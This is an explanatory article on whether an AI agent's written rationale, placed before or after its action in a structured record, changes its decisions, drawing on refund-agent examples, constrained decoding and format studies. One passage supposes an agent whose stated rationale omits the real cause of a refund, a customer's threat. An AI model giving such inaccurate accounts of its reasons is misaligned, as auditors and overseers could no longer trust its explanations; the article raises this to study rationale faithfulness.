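# Does Justifying an Action Before or After Choosing It Change What an AI Agent Decides?

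## Rationales, actions and the fields an agent fills in

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out what the model writes. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, describes most agents as models that use tools in a loop and respond to feedback from their environment. It includes issuing refunds as an example of what a customer-support agent can do. Many agents return each decision as a short structured record, with the choice in one field and the reasons for it in another. The record's designer has to choose which field comes first.

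The order of two fields can matter for a language model because of how it produces text, while for most software it is a matter of taste.

### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes as input the prompt plus everything it has written so far, and it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. Then the model runs again on the slightly longer text. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are the output tokens, the probability of a whole output is

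P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Every factor depends only on the prompt and on earlier tokens. The model can later write "on second thought, no," but it cannot change an earlier token. The program usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different decisions on different runs. It therefore makes more sense to ask how often an agent grants a request than to ask what the agent would do.

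Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026) drew a design rule from this in *GPTNT*. In their test, two models cooperate to defuse a simulated bomb, and each must write its thoughts before its move, because only text that comes before an action can influence it. When an earlier format left the order open, the models often wrote the move first. The rule is sound, but it doesn't establish whether the earlier text does influence the action, or how much.

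### The loop and the scaffold

A model that only produces text cannot look up an order or pay anyone. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that a language model is not an agent until something around it supplies memory and tools. The most basic version of this support is a loop in which software sends the model a prompt, the model writes an action, the software executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again.

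The surrounding software is called the scaffold or harness. Some engineers distinguish the two words, but *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses them interchangeably. It defines the scaffold as all the fixed code in the agent, including the standing instructions, the code that parses the model's tool calls and the code that extracts its final answer. The scaffold can affect performance considerably. Gertler and colleagues cite a set of 50 coding tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another. The comparison did not control for computing budget, so some of the gap may come from one scaffold letting the model work longer.

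*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) illustrates the loop with a simulated support desk. The agent has seven tools, including lookup_order, check_eligibility, issue_refund and escalate. Each step consists of a thought, a tool call and an observation, which is the tool's output. A written procedure requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item and confirm eligibility before issuing a refund. But the refund tool does not enforce this procedure and, like a real payment system, will refund an order whose eligibility nobody checked. The thought can affect the customer's bank balance only through the tokens the model writes next.

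### Schemas and constrained decoding

The scaffold has to extract the decision from the model's text, which is hard when the text is free prose. So developers ask for a fixed format, commonly JSON, in which an object is a list of named fields between braces. A schema specifies which fields the object must contain and what type of value each may hold. For a refund decision, a schema might require an "action" field containing either "grant" or "refuse", and a "rationale" field containing any text.

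A developer can describe the schema in the prompt, but the model may not follow it. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that, on complicated schemas, an older GPT-4 model matched the schema less than 40% of the time, while a newer model trained for this task reached 93%. Adding constrained decoding, which at each step blocks every token that would break the format, raised the rate to 100%.

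After each token the model writes, a program works out which tokens are allowed next. In an example from *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025), the model has just written an opening brace, so the only valid continuations are a quotation mark, which starts a field name, and a closing brace, which ends an empty object. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero. It has to repeat this process at every step because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the set of permitted tokens depends on what the model has written so far.

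Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, writes the operation as a formula. If p(v) is the model's own probability for token v, the constrained probability is

q(v) = p(v) / Z if the schema allows v, and q(v) = 0 otherwise,

where Z is the sum of p over all the allowed tokens. Suppose the model has reached the value of "action", and suppose for simplicity that each possible value is a single token. Left to itself it would give 30% to "grant", 20% to "refuse" and the remaining 50% to other words, such as "escalate". Then Z is 0.5, and the constrained probabilities are 60% for "grant" and 40% for "refuse". The ratio between the allowed words stays the same. An option missing from the schema is simply unavailable, however probable it was.

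Constrained decoding guarantees only the form of a record. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, warns that the values in a valid record can still be wrong.

Field names are tokens that come before their values, so Le tested whether a field's name affects the answer. The test used records with a reasoning field followed by an answer field. The reasoning field had either the neutral name "steps" or a full instruction to solve the problem step by step as its name. On a set of school mathematics problems, the longer name raised the accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 81% to 89%, but lowered that of another, Llama-3.2-3B, from 61% to 48%. The name changed accuracy even though the scaffold uses it only to find the value. A whole paragraph of reasons before the answer might have a larger effect.

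### A refund request in two orders

For example, a customer asks an online shop's customer-service agent for a refund on headphones 34 days after delivery. The shop's policy allows returns within 30 days and exceptions for faulty goods. The customer writes that the left earpiece stopped working in the first week, but sends no proof. The agent must grant or refuse the refund.

The headphones example needs only two options, but real support desks offer more, and *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes some of them. In one of its tasks, the agent may give a small goodwill credit but needs the finance department's approval for a larger refund. Another task also includes an unverified story, a comment in which the customer claims that a member of staff already agreed to a full refund.

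Here is a record of the decision with the reasons first:

```json
{
  "rationale": "The request is four days late, but the customer reports a fault in the first week.",
  "action": "grant"
}
```

And here is the same record with the decision first:

```json
{
  "action": "grant",
  "rationale": "The request is four days late, but the customer reports a fault in the first week."
}
```

The action is the choice that takes effect. Here it is the decision on a refund; in other systems it may be a move in a game, a score, a verdict on someone else's work or the answer to a question. The rationale is the set of reasons the model writes for the action, whether or not those reasons produced the choice.

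The first record is rationale-first and the second is action-first. They are identical as data, and a scaffold that looks up the action by its name will pay the customer in both cases, but the model generated them differently. In the rationale-first record, the model had already written the sentence about the late request and the early fault when it computed the probability of "grant". In the action-first record, it computed that probability from only the prompt and the field name, then wrote the reasons with "grant" already in the text. If the random draw had produced "refuse", the model would most likely have written reasons for refusing.

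Researchers can set up the same contrast without JSON. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) compares a "think-then-act" prompt with a "decide-then-explain" prompt, changing only the order of the output. The model, task description, answer format and scoring stay constant. In a deployed agent, the order may depend on the schema, the prompt or how the provider's software behaves.

### Reasoning before the record begins

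A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and it may wander or contain mistakes that the model later corrects. A rationale is a justification for someone to read. It can also serve as a chain of thought if it comes before the action. OpenAI's 2024 announcement recommends a separate reasoning field ahead of the answer for this purpose, and illustrates this with the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. A rationale written after the action cannot help the model choose it.

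Developers train reasoning models to produce a chain of thought, or thinking trace, before any visible output. As Ronacher (2026) points out in *What Is Reasoning*, the trace is ordinary text that the model writes to a scratchpad before its final answer, and companies usually hide it from users. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) represents a reasoning model's output as a trace R followed by an answer A. In OpenAI's reasoning models, the trace runs from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, and developers who use the company's interface cannot see it. OpenAI's two newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, reject requests to switch the reasoning off.

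When a reasoning model fills in the action-first record for the headphones, it typically writes its thinking trace first, then the action, then the rationale. It may have produced several pages of hidden reasoning about the 30-day limit and the broken earpiece before it writes the action, so swapping the two fields changes much less than in a model that starts directly with the record. Some agents still work without a trace. Parekh and colleagues turned extended reasoning off as far as each model allowed, because it used more than 4,000 tokens a turn, which meant waiting about a minute while the bomb's timer ran down.

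### Three questions that often run together

In *Gemini does not respect the order of the properties in a schema*, a post on Google's forum for AI developers, a programmer gives the usual argument for putting reasons first. The programmer says that a model that fills in the choice first can make up a rationale to justify it, whereas a rationale written first will determine the choice, much as in a chain of thought. This argument combines several claims that could be true or false separately.

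One possibility is that the order changes what the agent chooses. To check, a developer could run the headphone request many times in each order, keep everything else fixed and compare how often the agent grants the refund. A difference larger than chance would explain would be an order effect. With many different requests, comparing them one by one is safer than comparing totals, because ten refunds that turn into refusals would cancel out ten refusals that turn into refunds.

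Even if the order changes the choice, judging whether the new choice is better requires a standard. If the shop's policy ruled out every refund after 30 days, refusing would be correct and anyone could count the errors. The actual policy leaves room for judgement about faulty goods, so somebody has to define "better", perhaps as agreement with experienced staff or equal treatment of similar customers. Writing the reasons first could also make the choice worse, because the model might give too much weight to the customer's unproven story and overlook the deadline.

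Writing the rationale before the action does not necessarily make it a truer account of why the agent acted. Suppose the customer also threatened to post a bad review, and the threat tipped the agent towards granting the refund. The rationale about the early fault would then be a false explanation in both records, even if each fact in it were accurate and the refund were the right decision. Putting the rationale first means it can influence the action, but it does not remove the influence of the threat, which is still in the prompt. A shop might adopt the rationale-first record because its agent makes fewer mistakes that way. If the shop then shows the rationales to an auditor as the grounds for each refund, it is also assuming that they are the agent's real reasons, and fewer mistakes are not evidence of that.

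*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested three mid-sized models on questions about affordable housing, using 90 matched sets of prompts. The models had to give a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief explanation, or a brief explanation followed by a choice. The order affected the choices of all three models, one of them much more than the others. A vote for or against a housing proposal has no correct answer, so the shift alone does not make either order better. The paper also cautions against reading the explanations, in either position, as a transparent report of why a model chose as it did.

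## What the order of writing can and cannot change

The usual argument for putting an agent's reasons before its action has four steps:

1. A model writes from left to right, one token at a time.
2. The wording of a rationale that comes after the action cannot affect that action.
3. The wording of a rationale that comes before the action can affect it.
4. The wording does affect the action, and makes it better.

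Steps 2 and 3 follow from step 1. Step 4 is a claim about how particular models behave, and only experiments can support it.

Parekh and colleagues call anything a model writes after its action a post-hoc rationalization. This goes a little further than step 2, because timing alone doesn't show that an explanation is a rationalization. An agent might grant the headphone refund because of the early fault and then truthfully give that as its reason, even though it wrote the explanation too late for it to cause the refund.

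### Content and computation

A rationale written before the action can affect it through its content. A sentence about the early fault may make "grant" more likely, while one about the missed deadline may make it less likely. Researchers test this by replacing the rationale with a different one and checking whether the action changes.

A rationale written first also gives the model more computation before it chooses an action. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If the action comes first, the model has only its passes over the prompt and the few tokens of the field name. A 40-token rationale adds about 40 more passes, and each can use intermediate results from the ones before it. These passes could help even if the words contained nothing useful, so any improvement from putting the reasons first may come from the reasons or from the extra passes. *Where Do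 Embodied Decisions Come From?* separates the two effects by replacing the reasoning with meaningless padding of the same length.

### A refund rate for each order

Let x be everything in the prompt, r the rationale and a the action. The two orders split the probability of a complete record differently:

Rationale-first: p(r | x) × p(a | r, x)

Action-first: p(a | x) × p(r | a, x)

In the rationale-first order, the model draws a rationale and then draws an action given that rationale. To find how often it grants the refund, add up over all the rationales it might write:

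P(grant | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(grant | r, x).

In the action-first order there is nothing to add up. The refund rate is p(grant | x), which the model computes directly.

Suppose that for the headphones the model writes one of two kinds of rationale. With probability 0.6 it dwells on the early fault, and then grants the refund with probability 0.9. With probability 0.4 it dwells on the missed deadline, and then grants with probability 0.2. The rationale-first rate is

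0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62.

Suppose also that the same model grants the refund 45% of the time when it has to fill in the action first. Swapping the fields then changes the refund rate by 17 percentage points.

If both kinds of rationale in the example led to a refund 62% of the time instead, the content of the rationale would have no influence, but the 17-point gap would remain. The extra computation could produce such a gap.

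### Why the two rates ought to match

A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of rationale and action. The rationale-first numbers above imply this one:

| Rationale | Grant | Refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fault | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Missed deadline | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

An action-first model could produce the same table. It would grant the refund 62% of the time, and it would write the fault rationale after 87% of grants (0.54 / 0.62) and 16% of refusals (0.06 / 0.38). The refund rate is the total of the "Grant" column, which is the same whether the calculation starts from the rows or the columns.

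So the order may have no effect even when the rationale strongly affects the decision. In this table, the refund rate is 90% after one rationale and 20% after the other, yet swapping the fields changes nothing. A developer who finds no difference between the two orders has not shown that the rationale has no effect on the decision.

An action-first refund rate of 45% is inconsistent with the table, and no choice of rationales can fix this, because the model writes them after deciding whether to refund. In that case, no single joint distribution yields all of the model's conditional probabilities. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives a smaller example, a two-word sentence in which each word is either yes or no. One set of estimates, starting from the second word, gives "yes, yes" a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Another set, starting from the first word, gives the same sentence a probability of 0.1 ×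 0.1 = 0.01.

In a narrow sense, an ordinary language model can never contradict itself in this way. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that, for strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of size |V|, a next-token model supplies |V|^L − 1 free conditional probabilities, exactly the number needed to fix one joint distribution. With a two-token vocabulary and strings of length two, there are four strings and three free probabilities: one for the first token and one for the second token after each possible first token. This holds even for an untrained model. But the two refund records are different strings, usually following different prompts, and this kind of consistency does not tie their probabilities together. Those probabilities conflict only if one treats both records as the same decision with the same reasons.

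A shop would want the same decision whether the justification comes before or after the action, since the order of the fields is no reason to refund a customer. But a difference between the two orders might be accurate as a prediction of text, because people who announce a decision and then defend it may decide differently from people who reason their way to one.

### Where a gap can come from

Training does not directly teach a model to make the two orders agree. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a model assigns a text the same probability in any fixed order, including left-to-right and right-to-left, provided it captures every conditional probability accurately. But a model trained in one order does not explicitly learn the conditional probabilities that another order needs. Checking agreement on long texts would require training similar models, one for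 each order, because estimating the missing probabilities by sampling from a single model takes too much computing. For the refund record, which has only two possible actions, repeated runs in each order are enough to check agreement.

*Why think step by step?* (2023) suggests why a direct answer may go wrong. In its experiments, language models were trained on data that varied in which variables appeared together. When two variables had often appeared together, the models could predict one from the other almost perfectly without intermediate steps. When they had not, the direct predictions shifted towards the variable's overall frequency. A model that has read many refund decisions, but few that combine a late request with an early fault, might likewise start from the general refund rate and give too little weight to the details. Writing a rationale first could help it infer from the fault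 that the policy's exception applies, and then use the exception to reach a decision. This works only if the model is good at each smaller step. In the experiments, the intermediate steps were unreliable when models could not estimate the conditional probabilities.

The software that picks the tokens can also cause a gap. A coherent model's two rates match only if the software draws tokens at the model's own probabilities, and many experiments take the most probable token every time instead. Suppose that in the example the fault rationale now leads to a refund with probability 0.6 and the deadline rationale with probability 0.1, and treat each kind of rationale as a single choice. The overall refund rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40. Software that always takes the most probable option picks the fault rationale and then "grant" when the rationale comes first, but picks "refuse" when the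 action comes first. Swapping the fields therefore reverses the decision, even though both answers come from the same joint distribution.

Constrained decoding can have a similar effect, because it usually rescales probabilities one step at a time. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DConstrain*, consider a format that allows only the strings "aa" and "bb", and a model that gives "a" a probability of 0.9 in each position. Rescaling over whole strings makes "aa" 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 98.8% likely. Sampling the first letter and then forcing the second to match makes it 90% likely. If a refund record's schema allows "grant" and "refuse" but not "escalate", the program rescales the probabilities of the two allowed decisions when the model reaches the decision field, which comes after the rationale in one order and before it in the other. The two refund rates can then differ even if the unconstrained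 rates agree.

### What a later rationale can still affect

Step 2 shows only that the wording of a rationale cannot affect an action written earlier in the same output. An agent's reasons can still affect its actions in other ways.

A request for reasons can affect the action even if the model writes the reasons afterwards, because the request is already in the prompt when the model computes the action. A model that has to decide and then justify the decision to the customer may decide differently from a model that only has to decide. Refusing under a 30-day rule takes one sentence to defend, while an exception for an unproven fault takes several, so the request might push the agent towards refusing. A developer could test for this by comparing a prompt that asks only for an action with one that asks for an action followed by reasons. The model has written no reasons before it acts in either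 case, so any difference beyond chance must come from the request. This effect cannot occur if the developer enforces the schema by constrained decoding and never mentions the rationale in the prompt, because nothing in the model's input then indicates that reasons will follow.

Agents also work in loops, and a rationale that follows one action precedes the next. Suppose the refund agent calls lookup_order (a₁), explains that it wants the delivery date because the customer reports a fault (r₁), and receives the answer that delivery was 34 days ago (o₁). The probability of its second action is then

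Action-first: p(a₂ | x, a₁, r₁, o₁)

Rationale-first: p(a₂ | x, r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂).

The first rationale, r₁, is part of the input in both orders, so the action-first agent lacks only r₂, the reasoning about the newest result. Its absence may matter a lot if the result is surprising, and very little if the plan in r₁ already covers it.

The bomb-defusing game shows how much an agent may depend on such carry-over. The player who handles the bomb sees one side at a time, and the scaffold supplies only the current view and a picture from the previous turn. Parekh and colleagues describe the written thoughts as a working memory that lets the player build up an account of the bomb without keeping every earlier image. This requires a scaffold that keeps the text in the history. If it saves the actions but drops the rationales to reduce costs, later steps can't use them. Keeping the rationales also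 has a risk. An agent that grants a refund by chance and then writes a one-sided defence of it will see that defence when it considers a goodwill credit.

A rationale written after the action can still affect whether a refund is paid if the scaffold waits for the complete record before paying. A human reviewer or a second model could then read the reasons and block the refund, although the value in the action field would stay the same.

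Explanations can also affect actions through training. The same weights produce the action and the explanation, so training a model to write explanations after its actions may change how it computes the actions. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* proposes this role for reasoning in capable driving and robot models, which did better in its tests when they decided first. But the paper warns that this comparison is not a clean test of order, because the models also differed in training. Only the think-first models learned to predict actions with the reasoning in their input. The paper also reports a closer test, in which a model trained to think first was run in the decide-first order.

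### Models that do not write from left to right

Step 1 of the argument does not hold for every language model. A masked diffusion model starts with a fixed number of blank positions and predicts all of them at once. It typically keeps its most confident predictions, blanks out the rest and predicts again, using the kept tokens on either side of each blank as input. An answer at the start of the text can therefore be among the last tokens the model settles on.

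Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, tested whether this protects a model's accuracy when the answer has to come first. They compared LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch, with Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model. One of their tests, ReasonOrderQA, has 1,000 problems. In each, the model must find a few numbers in about 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text and use them to calculate a formula. The formulas have four levels of difficulty, from X + Y + Z to (X − Y × Z) × W. They prompted the models to give the numbers, then the reasoning, then the answer, or to give the same parts in reverse order.

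| Model and rule for filling blanks | Accuracy, answer last | Accuracy, answer first | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, left to right | 91.8% | 29.4% | 68.0% |
| LLaDA, most confident first | 69.0% | 57.3% | 17.0% |
| LLaDA, random order | 60.1% | 51.1% | 15.0% |
| LLaDA, forced left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 26.3% |

Qwen went from being much more accurate than LLaDA to much less accurate when it could not reason first. LLaDA's accuracy also fell, by 17%, which is more than the 14% maximum that the paper's abstract gives for diffusion models.

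Yu and colleagues attribute LLaDA's stability to its confidence rule, which postpones hard tokens. Consistent with this, LLaDA completed the answer later for harder formulas, at about step 10 of 256 for the easiest, step 63 for the third level and step 203 for the hardest. When the researchers forced it to fill the blanks from left to right, it completed the answer by about step 13 at every level. But filling the blanks in random order produced a slightly smaller relative drop in accuracy than the confidence rule did, and two other rules based on the model's certainty produced drops of 9.8% and 19.7%. The confidence rule raises accuracy in both orders, but much of LLaDA's stability when the order changes seems to come from something else, perhaps from predicting every position at once, which it does even when forced to fill the blanks from left to right.

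The protection fails under several conditions. On the second level, X + Y − Z, finding the numbers is about as hard as combining them, so the model's confidence is a poor guide to what to settle first. Accuracy stalled at around 55% after about 20 steps. On the third level, (X + Y) × Z, the arithmetic is clearly harder than finding the numbers, and accuracy kept rising, from about 25% at step 20 to about 35%. LLaDA solved only one of the 109 hardest formulas, so settling an answer late does not ensure that it is correct.

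Longer outputs also weakened the effect. With room for 64 tokens, LLaDA located nearly all the hidden numbers within 11 steps at every difficulty level. With room for 256, it needed 49 to 87 steps on the three easier levels, and its accuracy stopped improving sooner. This is a drawback because difficult problems need room for long reasoning.

Training history may also matter. Dream-7B, a diffusion model derived from a left-to-right one, had a gap of 46% between the two orders on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen's gap on GSM8K was 67%, and LLaDA's was below 5%. But on ReasonOrderQA, Dream's gap was 16%, about the same as LLaDA's.

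A diffusion model can still perform worse when software enforces an order. Cao and colleagues studied 2,495 function-calling cases, in which a model fills in the named arguments of a tool, such as an order number and an amount. Earlier decoders of this type fixed the order of the fields because a conventional decoder that allows any order needs a separate state for every possible set of completed fields. That means at least 2ᵏ states for k required fields, or 1,024 for ten. DConstrain instead uses k bits to track which fields are complete, so it can leave the order free.

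Under constrained decoding, removing the fixed order raised LLaDA2.2's accuracy from 72.7% to 81.6% and DiffusionGemma's from 37.3% to 81.6%. Every output matched its schema in both conditions. Without constrained decoding, each model's accuracy differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points between prompts for a fixed order and prompts for a free order. So enforcing the order, rather than asking for it, lowered accuracy. Cao and colleagues conclude that the fixed order had ruled out valid records to which the models assigned higher probability.

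Their experiment moved the arguments of a tool call and did not compare a rationale with an action. Both models also write long outputs in blocks, finishing each block before starting the next. DiffusionGemma's blocks are 256 tokens long, enough for a short record, but LLaDA2.2's are only 32. If LLaDA2.2 puts its action at the start of a record, any part of the rationale beyond the first block comes too late to affect the action, as in a left-to-right model.

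## Effects of order and effects of format

Many experiments compare free text with JSON. Developers often cite them as evidence about whether an agent should give its reasons before or after its choice, but few were designed to test order. Most test for a format effect, which is a change caused by requiring a format such as JSON, whatever the order of the fields.

Suppose an agent's prompt asks for a paragraph of reasoning and then a decision. An engineer changes it to ask for a JSON record, and the agent starts making more mistakes. The cause could be the order, if the record puts the action first. It could also be the longer prompt, which now has to describe the schema, or the new field names in the model's input. Or the model may be reasoning less, if it writes two sentences in the "rationale" field where it used to write ten.

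Let A(format, order) be the share of correct decisions. If the old prompt put the reasons first and the new record puts the action first, the loss has two parts:

A(text, rationale-first) − A(JSON, action-first)
= [A(text, rationale-first) − A(JSON, rationale-first)]
+ [A(JSON, rationale-first) − A(JSON, action-first)].

The first bracket is the format effect and the second is the order effect. In a fall from 90% to 50%, format could account for 5 points and order for 35, or the reverse. Measuring only the two endpoints cannot separate the two effects.

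### The dispute over JSON mode

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that format restrictions made language models worse at reasoning. The study tested models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all now several generations old, with nine wordings of the prompt for each task. The tasks, in which the model's answer counts as its action, included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names.

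In one condition, the models wrote free text. In another, the prompt required JSON with a reason followed by an answer. In a third, the models used JSON mode, a provider setting that forces the output to be valid JSON.

| Task and model | Free text | JSON by instruction | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Last Letter, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
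| Last Letter, Llama 3 8B | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| GSM8K, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |

Gemini did at least as well in instructed JSON as in free text but almost completely failed Last Letter in JSON mode, so JSON itself can't be the whole explanation. Tam and colleagues found that 100% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON-mode responses on Last Letter put the "answer" key before the "reason" key, so the model answered before explaining. They give that figure for only one model on one task, but they also attribute the large drop in JSON mode on reasoning tasks in general to the order of the keys.

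Order does not explain every result in the table. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more than half its accuracy on Last Letter when the prompt asked for JSON, even with the reason first. However, its accuracy varied widely across the nine prompts, with a standard deviation of 29 points. Some low scores also reflect output that could not be parsed. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on GSM8K when the prompt specified a JSON schema, but 60% of those responses did not parse. It scored 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying a schema.

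A format can also improve performance. On a medical task with 49 possible diagnoses, Gemini scored 41.6% in free text and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode prevented errors in choosing a diagnosis by restricting the possible answers.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt, which sells structured-generation software and so has a stake in the result. Kurt mainly objected that the free-text and JSON-mode prompts differed. The JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 required the model to use "the tool" but included no tool name, schema or mention of JSON.

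Kurt also objected to using a second language model to extract the answers. On the same set of saved free-text responses, measured accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the second model, and 61% with a more flexible pattern. The extraction method alone therefore changed measured accuracy by up to 26 points.

Kurt then reran Llama 3 8B with new prompts. Constrained decoding raised its accuracy from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on Last Letter, and from 41% to 44% on Shuffled Objects, where the model tracks who holds what after a series of swaps. These gains are small. Four points on Last Letter is six questions out of 150, and Kurt gives no margin of error. For Last Letter, Kurt had also rewritten the prompt, put the reasoning first, and added a worked example with four names, so the gap between Kurt's 77% and the original 7.6% has several possible causes.

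*The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (Castillo, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of order. Castillo tested Gemini 1.5 Flash with a schema that listed "reasoning" and then "answer", and accuracy fell by more than ten points on every task. The cause was Google's software library, which sorted the fields alphabetically, putting the answer first. Castillo renamed "answer" to "solution", which comes after "reasoning" in the alphabet, and reports that this resolved the drop. In the final results, Gemini scored 93.0% on GSM8K with the schema and 93.7% in free text, and 81.3% on Last Letter with the schema and 82.7% in free text.

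Those final figures also reflect better prompts, so order can't account for the whole rise from the 47.8% and 0.7% in the original paper. Castillo's free-text score on Shuffled Objects was 97.2%, against 58.2% in the original, and field order plays no part in free text. On that task, the schema still lowered Gemini's score by 11 points after the fields were in the right order, which looks like a format effect. Castillo concluded that developers should run their own tests.

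### Prompts, decoders and room to reason

Later experiments matched their conditions more carefully. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) converted one template into free text, JSON, XML and YAML. They ran GPT-4o on eight datasets with five versions of the instructions and compared the formats question by question. They found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

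The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of dataset and format, each judged at two thresholds of statistical significance. The five exceptions come from only three combinations, and one of those is an improvement: YAML raised GPT-4o's accuracy on Last Letter from 94.0% to 97.7%. Some of the null results are weak, however. On a dataset with 40 questions, GPT-4o's scores of 25% in free text and 33% in JSON were not significantly different. Among other models, GPT-4.1 fell from 98.5% to 85.9% on Shuffled Objects in JSON, while the reasoning model o3 was consistently resilient. All the templates put the reasoning before the answer, so these results don't show the effect of an action-first record.

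Asking for JSON in the prompt and enforcing it with software are also separate treatments. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave six open-weight models the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. There was a significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those 39 the effect appeared with the prompt alone. The prompt lowered scores by 3.9 points on average and the constraint by 1.6. Three recent commercial models lost little or nothing from the prompt, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on mathematics when XML was enforced.

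A JSON prompt is usually longer than a free-text prompt and requests more analysis. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) controlled for this with a prose prompt that requested the same analysis as the JSON schema but did not require a particular format. On hard competition mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with a short request to think step by step, 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5% with JSON. The longer instructions therefore accounted for 8 points of the drop, and the format for about 28.

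Much of Haiku's loss came from responses that reached the token limit before finishing. GPT-4o-mini's loss had another cause, since it still lost 28 points when Fan quadrupled the limit and no response was cut off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in all three conditions.

Lee and colleagues found that Haiku 4.5 did about one point better on mathematics when the prompt asked for JSON, but Fan found the opposite. Fan used only the hardest problems and a 1,774-character schema that also required the model to restate the problem and verify its steps. Prompts that ask for JSON can evidently differ greatly in what else they require of a model.

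A required format can leave a model no room to reason before it answers. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to answer through a tool call, it wrote the tool's arguments with no reasoning before them and scored 10%, compared with 60% when it could reason freely. A support agent that must call issue_refund immediately, with no field for reasons, is in a similar position. Its developer might blame the JSON for mistakes caused by the missing reasoning.

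### Reasoning freely, then formatting

One remedy is to let the model reason in ordinary prose and produce the record afterwards. Tam and colleagues did this in two steps, using a second request to convert the first response into the required format. For most models, accuracy was nearly the same as in free text. Fan put both stages into one response, with a separator between them. This raised Haiku's score from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%. With free reasoning, the two models scored 89.0% and 59.6%, respectively.

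A third version switches on constrained decoding partway through a response. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, usually the one that would end its response, and the software then forces it to write the record. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that this added fewer than 15 tokens, while the two-step version nearly doubled token use.

As with a thinking trace, the agent reasons before choosing an action even if the record lists the action first. This protects the agent from a badly ordered schema but makes the method unsuitable for measuring the effect of field order.

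The two-step version has another complication if a different model does the converting. Nguyen and colleagues used a model with 32 billion parameters to convert the responses of models with as few as 1.7 billion. The larger model may have corrected some answers while converting them.

### What constrained decoding does to a correct answer

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, constrained decoding cannot make a correct answer less likely. Suppose granting the headphone refund is correct. After some particular reasoning, the model gives "grant" a probability of 0.40, "refuse" 0.40 and outputs that the schema forbids 0.20. The allowed outputs add up to Z = 0.8. Rescaling therefore raises the probability of "grant" from P to P/Z:

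0.40 / 0.8 = 0.50.

Z is at most 1, so P/Z is at least P. For an answer of several tokens, the software rescales at every step, and Z becomes the product of the allowed shares along the path to the correct answer. The wrong answer "refuse" also rises to 0.50 here, because the constraint doesn't depend on which decision is right. The gain comes entirely from probability that would have gone to useless outputs.

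The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer, and it holds the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning fixed. It therefore does not show that an action-first schema is harmless, because putting the action first removes the reasoning that the model would otherwise have had as input. Suppose that without the reasoning the model gives "grant" a probability of only 0.20, with Z still at 0.8. Constrained decoding raises this to 0.25. It helps in both orders, as the proof requires, but the action-first agent is half as likely to make the right decision as the reasoning-first agent.

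Constraints on the reasoning itself are a separate case. Nguyen and colleagues show that a constraint that removes some good and some bad lines of reasoning can raise or lower accuracy. A JSON schema enforced from the first token may be such a constraint, since it stops the model from working through the problem before it starts writing the JSON.

The experiments used eleven open models, ten to solve the tasks and one to convert responses. When the prompt and expected format matched, constrained decoding generally equalled or beat unconstrained decoding. The paper attributes most of the apparent damage in earlier work to comparisons between prompts and formats that were not equivalent. Its JSON schema always put the reason before the answer.

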